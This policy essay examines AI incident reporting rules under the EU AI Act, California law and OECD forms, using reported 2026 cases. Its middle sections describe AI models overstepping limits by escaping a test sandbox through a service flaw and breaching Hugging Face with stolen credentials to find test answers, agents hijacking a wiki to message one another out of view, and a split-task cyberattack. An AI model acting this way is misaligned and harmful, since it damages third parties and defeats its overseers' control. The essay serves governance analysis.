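Garris describes the draft as a "minimally sufficient" set of facts for a report. It does not specify who must report an incident, when, or to which authority, and it does not cover how to run a reporting system or who should own one. His team has compared the draft with CVE, American and European reporting rules for medical products, the EU's AI Act and California's law, so that it can supply the details about AI that those schemes lack.

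This narrow scope should make the standard easier to finish, because countries are more likely to agree on a field for the type of harm than on which companies to punish for not reporting. But a standard that doesn't require reporting gives companies little reason to file, so d in the adoption rule stays near zero until a law, a customer or an insurer requires the reports. NIST might have produced a format sooner, but at its May 2026 workshop McGregor was still listing common data fields among the things NIST could work on.

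### Who has to report, and by when

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The EU has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable models.

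| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 |
| Trigger | Serious incident or widespread infringement | Serious incident | "Critical safety incident" |
| Recipient | National authority where it happened | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
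| Deadline | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 in the gravest cases | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery |
| In force | December 2027 at the earliest | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The Act doesn't define many of these terms, and companies have complained that they can't build a reporting process around them.

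In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance and a draft form for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and it took comments until 7 November. The European Commission (2025) said it would align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". Companies may send an incomplete report first and add to it later, according to the guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*. The Commission expected the reporting duty to begin in August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendment has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

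The delay did not affect the most capable models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that on 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice adds firm deadlines to the requirement to report "without undue delay". Companies that sign it have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

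The Commission published a separate form for general-purpose AI models in November 2025. If a hiring agent built on such a model rejected people because of their ethnicity, the company selling the agent and the company that trained the model might each have to report it, on different forms, to different authorities. Someone would then have to recognize that both reports described the same event.

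The EU's draft guidance deals badly with incidents that build up gradually. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* cites a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless and had Claude carry them out. No single task was clearly a serious incident, but together they made up a large attack.

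California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words, so companies have only one threshold to learn. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that this threshold is far too high. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and one of them requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The report itself needs little more than the date and a short summary.

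The Californian reports go to the state's emergency office and are not public. In the EU, confidentiality rules protect companies' secrets, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the Commission and member states can share information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Some American state laws, by contrast, restrict what a state may pass on about companies' internal use of AI, even when the federal government could deal with the problem better.

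### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and confined them to an environment without internet access, where the only outside link was a service that fetched software for them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in this service, used it to get online, and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might store the answers to their test. They then broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

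Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had carried out a campaign of more than 17,000 actions, but it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI publicly linked the attack to its own testing on 21 July. A month later it published a technical report acknowledging that it had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's agents had also got into other companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

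The OECD's monitor recorded the Hugging Face attack at least three times. On 21 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) stated that the attackers stole no customer data. A week later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added four other platforms and reported the theft of some data. In August, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combined the event with others involving Anthropic and Meta, and mentioned an investigation by Alabama.

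AI wrote the summaries, and each may be a fair account of the news at the time. But anyone counting entries would count the Hugging Face attack three times and treat events at three companies as one. CVE's shared numbers prevent this kind of confusion for software flaws. Adding the OECD's 29 criteria to every entry would not, because none of them identifies the incident.

### The incident on the OECD's form

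The table puts the public facts into some of the OECD's fields and shows what an EU official would still need to know.

| OECD field | Public facts | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first known occurrence | July 2026 for the break-in | When OpenAI found out, which affects the deadline |
| Country | Unclear | Whether the attack affected organisations in the EU |
| System and version | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Whether each model was on the EU market |
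| System's role | Direct cause | Indirect causes also count |
| Harm type | Economic or property | Whether the harm was serious enough |
| Quantified harm | No figure | No fixed threshold |
| Several AI systems involved | Yes | Each model's release status matters |
| Autonomy | Highest level | No equivalent test |
| Action taken | Both companies strengthened their safeguards | Detailed corrective measures |

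The biggest mismatch concerns whether the model was on the market. The nearest OECD field, breadth of deployment, ranges from a pilot project to use across several countries, but has no option for an internal test. A reporter could tick "other" and add an explanation that a person would understand, but a program sorting thousands of reports probably wouldn't process it correctly.

The OECD form's severity field and the AI Act both use the term "serious incident", but they set different thresholds for it. OpenAI could tick "serious incident" on the OECD form for an event that doesn't meet the Act's definition. A mapping that copied this answer into a report under the Act would class the event as a serious incident without anyone having checked it against the legal definition.

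Much of what outsiders wanted to know has no field of its own. In July, Arnold and Llerena asked, among other things, how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the models had received, and how long OpenAI took to detect the escape. A full trace could answer some of these questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish agent traces that show what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Publishing full traces could teach other attackers the method, so it might be safer to give them to investigators and release edited versions to the public.

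### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

California law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less certain because the law's fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. That category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply.

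The category also requires the deception to demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack demonstrated this, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. It also isn't obvious that the models deceived anyone, since they may simply have used every available means to pass the test. A company must therefore answer questions that normally take an investigation to settle before it can decide whether it has to report.

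European lawyers argued about whether the AI Act's reporting rules cover incidents involving unreleased models. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting rules, since it began in an internal test of an unreleased model. He adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies only to models on the market. He considers this a serious gap because companies run their most demanding tests before release, and he points out that aviation accident investigators also cover test flights.

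But the exemption does not cover real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, but its models attacked real servers.

GPT-5.6 Sol is an even bigger problem for Küsters' argument. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI says the unreleased model was mainly responsible, but that may not do much to remove the duty, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly.

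It is still unclear whether the harm was serious. Hugging Face has not published an estimate of its losses. Many developers rely on the platform, but that doesn't necessarily make it critical infrastructure.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. That seems the better reading, mainly because a released model took part. If the unreleased model had acted alone, the legal case for a report would have been much weaker, even though Hugging Face could have suffered the same damage.

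### What OpenAI filed and what the Commission asked next

Herbosch says OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. The only formal report the Commission has publicly confirmed concerned a different incident, earlier in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm.

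Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found no category of harm in the Act's definition that clearly fits the wiki. OpenAI had just called for better disclosure across the industry, so a narrow reading of its own duties would have looked bad. The Commission didn't reveal when the report arrived, so outsiders couldn't judge whether OpenAI had filed without undue delay. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before disclosing it. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, so a system that relied only on the company's monitoring might never have produced a report.

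The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). There are too few cases to show a pattern, but whether an incident is formally reported clearly doesn't depend on harm alone. A database built from these reports would include the wiki incident, which is not known to have hurt anyone, and could leave out worse ones.

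The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model companies on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's attacks. The office found these documents insufficient and asked for more in October, according to The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

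The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A good form could have recorded the locations and the companies' changes from the start. The number of incidents is more revealing, because the Commission had to ask the companies for it and their answers depend on what they count as one incident.

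People who spoke to Bloomberg said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The same people said the attacks might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument succeeds, the Commission could fine the companies without settling whether they had a duty to report the attacks. The reporting gap for unreleased models would then remain.

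### When a safety report becomes evidence

Engineers need records of accidents to improve their products, but a customer's lawyer can use the same records to show that the company knew about a defect. McGregor told the NIST workshop that this double use makes reporting accidents and malfunctions politically difficult. He said companies share information about attacks on their systems more easily because they all want more secure products and can blame the attacker.

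Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting the misdirected refund costs the shop €300 in staff time. Suppose also that the report has a 2 per cent chance of reaching a court and adding €50,000 to what the shop has to pay, an expected cost of €1,000. Reporting then costs €1,300 on average, and the shop gains almost nothing from it.

If a law required the report and inspectors discovered one in twenty hidden incidents, the fine would have to exceed €26,000 before hiding cost more than reporting. If the law also stopped courts from using the report against the shop, a fine of just over €6,000 would be enough. The shop would still have to hand over its traces and emails in a lawsuit, so Ana could prove her case without the report. The calculation ignores conscience and reputation, which lead some companies to report anyway.

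The EU gives companies that report incidents some protection. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that reporting a serious incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the code of practice contains the same assurance. This should reassure a company that fears the AI Office will treat a report as a confession, but it does not by itself prevent others from using the facts in the report.

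Governments may be able to start recording AI failures without solving the liability problem. McGregor notes that they use a lot of AI, so they have their own reasons to keep such records. A tax office could contractually require its suppliers to report every misdirected refund in the ISO format. That would create some of the missing demand without a new law, though only for the systems that governments buy.

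### What the leading AI companies already share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a private channel where members warn each other about weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that the Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

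These exchanges resemble the small groups that share cyberattack warnings, where members know each other and have similar problems. They're less likely to help with accidents like Ana's, because a misdirected refund is neither an attack nor a dangerous capability, and the shop isn't a member. The public also can't check what the members share.

One of the Forum's three warnings to the NIST workshop about reporting rules was that rules for sharing information shouldn't accidentally trigger a duty to report. This concern is reasonable, because a company that had to notify a regulator every time it warned a competitor about a weakness might stop sending warnings. A legislator could address this by making the duty depend on the incident itself, whether or not the company has told anyone else.

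The Forum also warned against deadlines that leave no time for proper analysis. The EU's two-day limit for the most serious incidents would be too short to find a root cause, but a company can report what it knows and send the rest later, as banks and drug companies already do. Finally, the Forum warned that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the ability to respond. California's emergency office could receive a perfect report about an escaped model and still lack the staff to act on it.

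The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in narrow rules. Its warnings are better reasons to design the rules carefully than to omit them.

### Mandatory reports and reports without names

Tim Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school worries that badly designed rules could discourage companies from disclosing incidents. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), he argues that the main aim should be rapid disclosure and cooperation on repairs. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack without a clear duty to do so, which supports his view that companies sometimes volunteer information. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. The wiki case is a better test of what companies do when nobody else knows about an incident, and there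 OpenAI kept quiet for weeks.

Arnold and Llerena argue for wider mandatory reporting. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or expose security failures, even if nobody was harmed. Most reports would use a short form, with longer forms for the most serious events. Companies could send less urgent reports at regular intervals, so their engineers wouldn't have to write one in the middle of an emergency. Regulators would also have the power to ask follow-up questions, because no form can anticipate everything they will need to know.

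They also warn that if only a company's own risk assessment can trigger a report, the company can avoid reporting by doing fewer assessments or doing them badly. A minimum standard for assessments would close that loophole, but it would burden companies that already do them well.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise their reports and combine several into one. This would reduce the legal and commercial risk of reporting, and it could work well for common accidents. For example, a regulator could publish the number and usual causes of misdirected refunds across hundreds of shops without naming any shop.

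But anonymity makes duplicates even harder to recognise, and the regulator can't tell whether fifty failures came from fifty models or one. It would be better for the regulator to receive the names, use them to match reports, and remove them before publication. Companies would then have to trust the regulator to keep the names secret, including from courts.

Leaving out names offers little protection when a report concerns one of the most capable models, because only a handful of companies make such models. Anyone who follows the industry would recognize OpenAI from a description of an escaped model that attacked a hosting platform to find test answers. To hide the company, the regulator would also have to remove the details that make the report useful.
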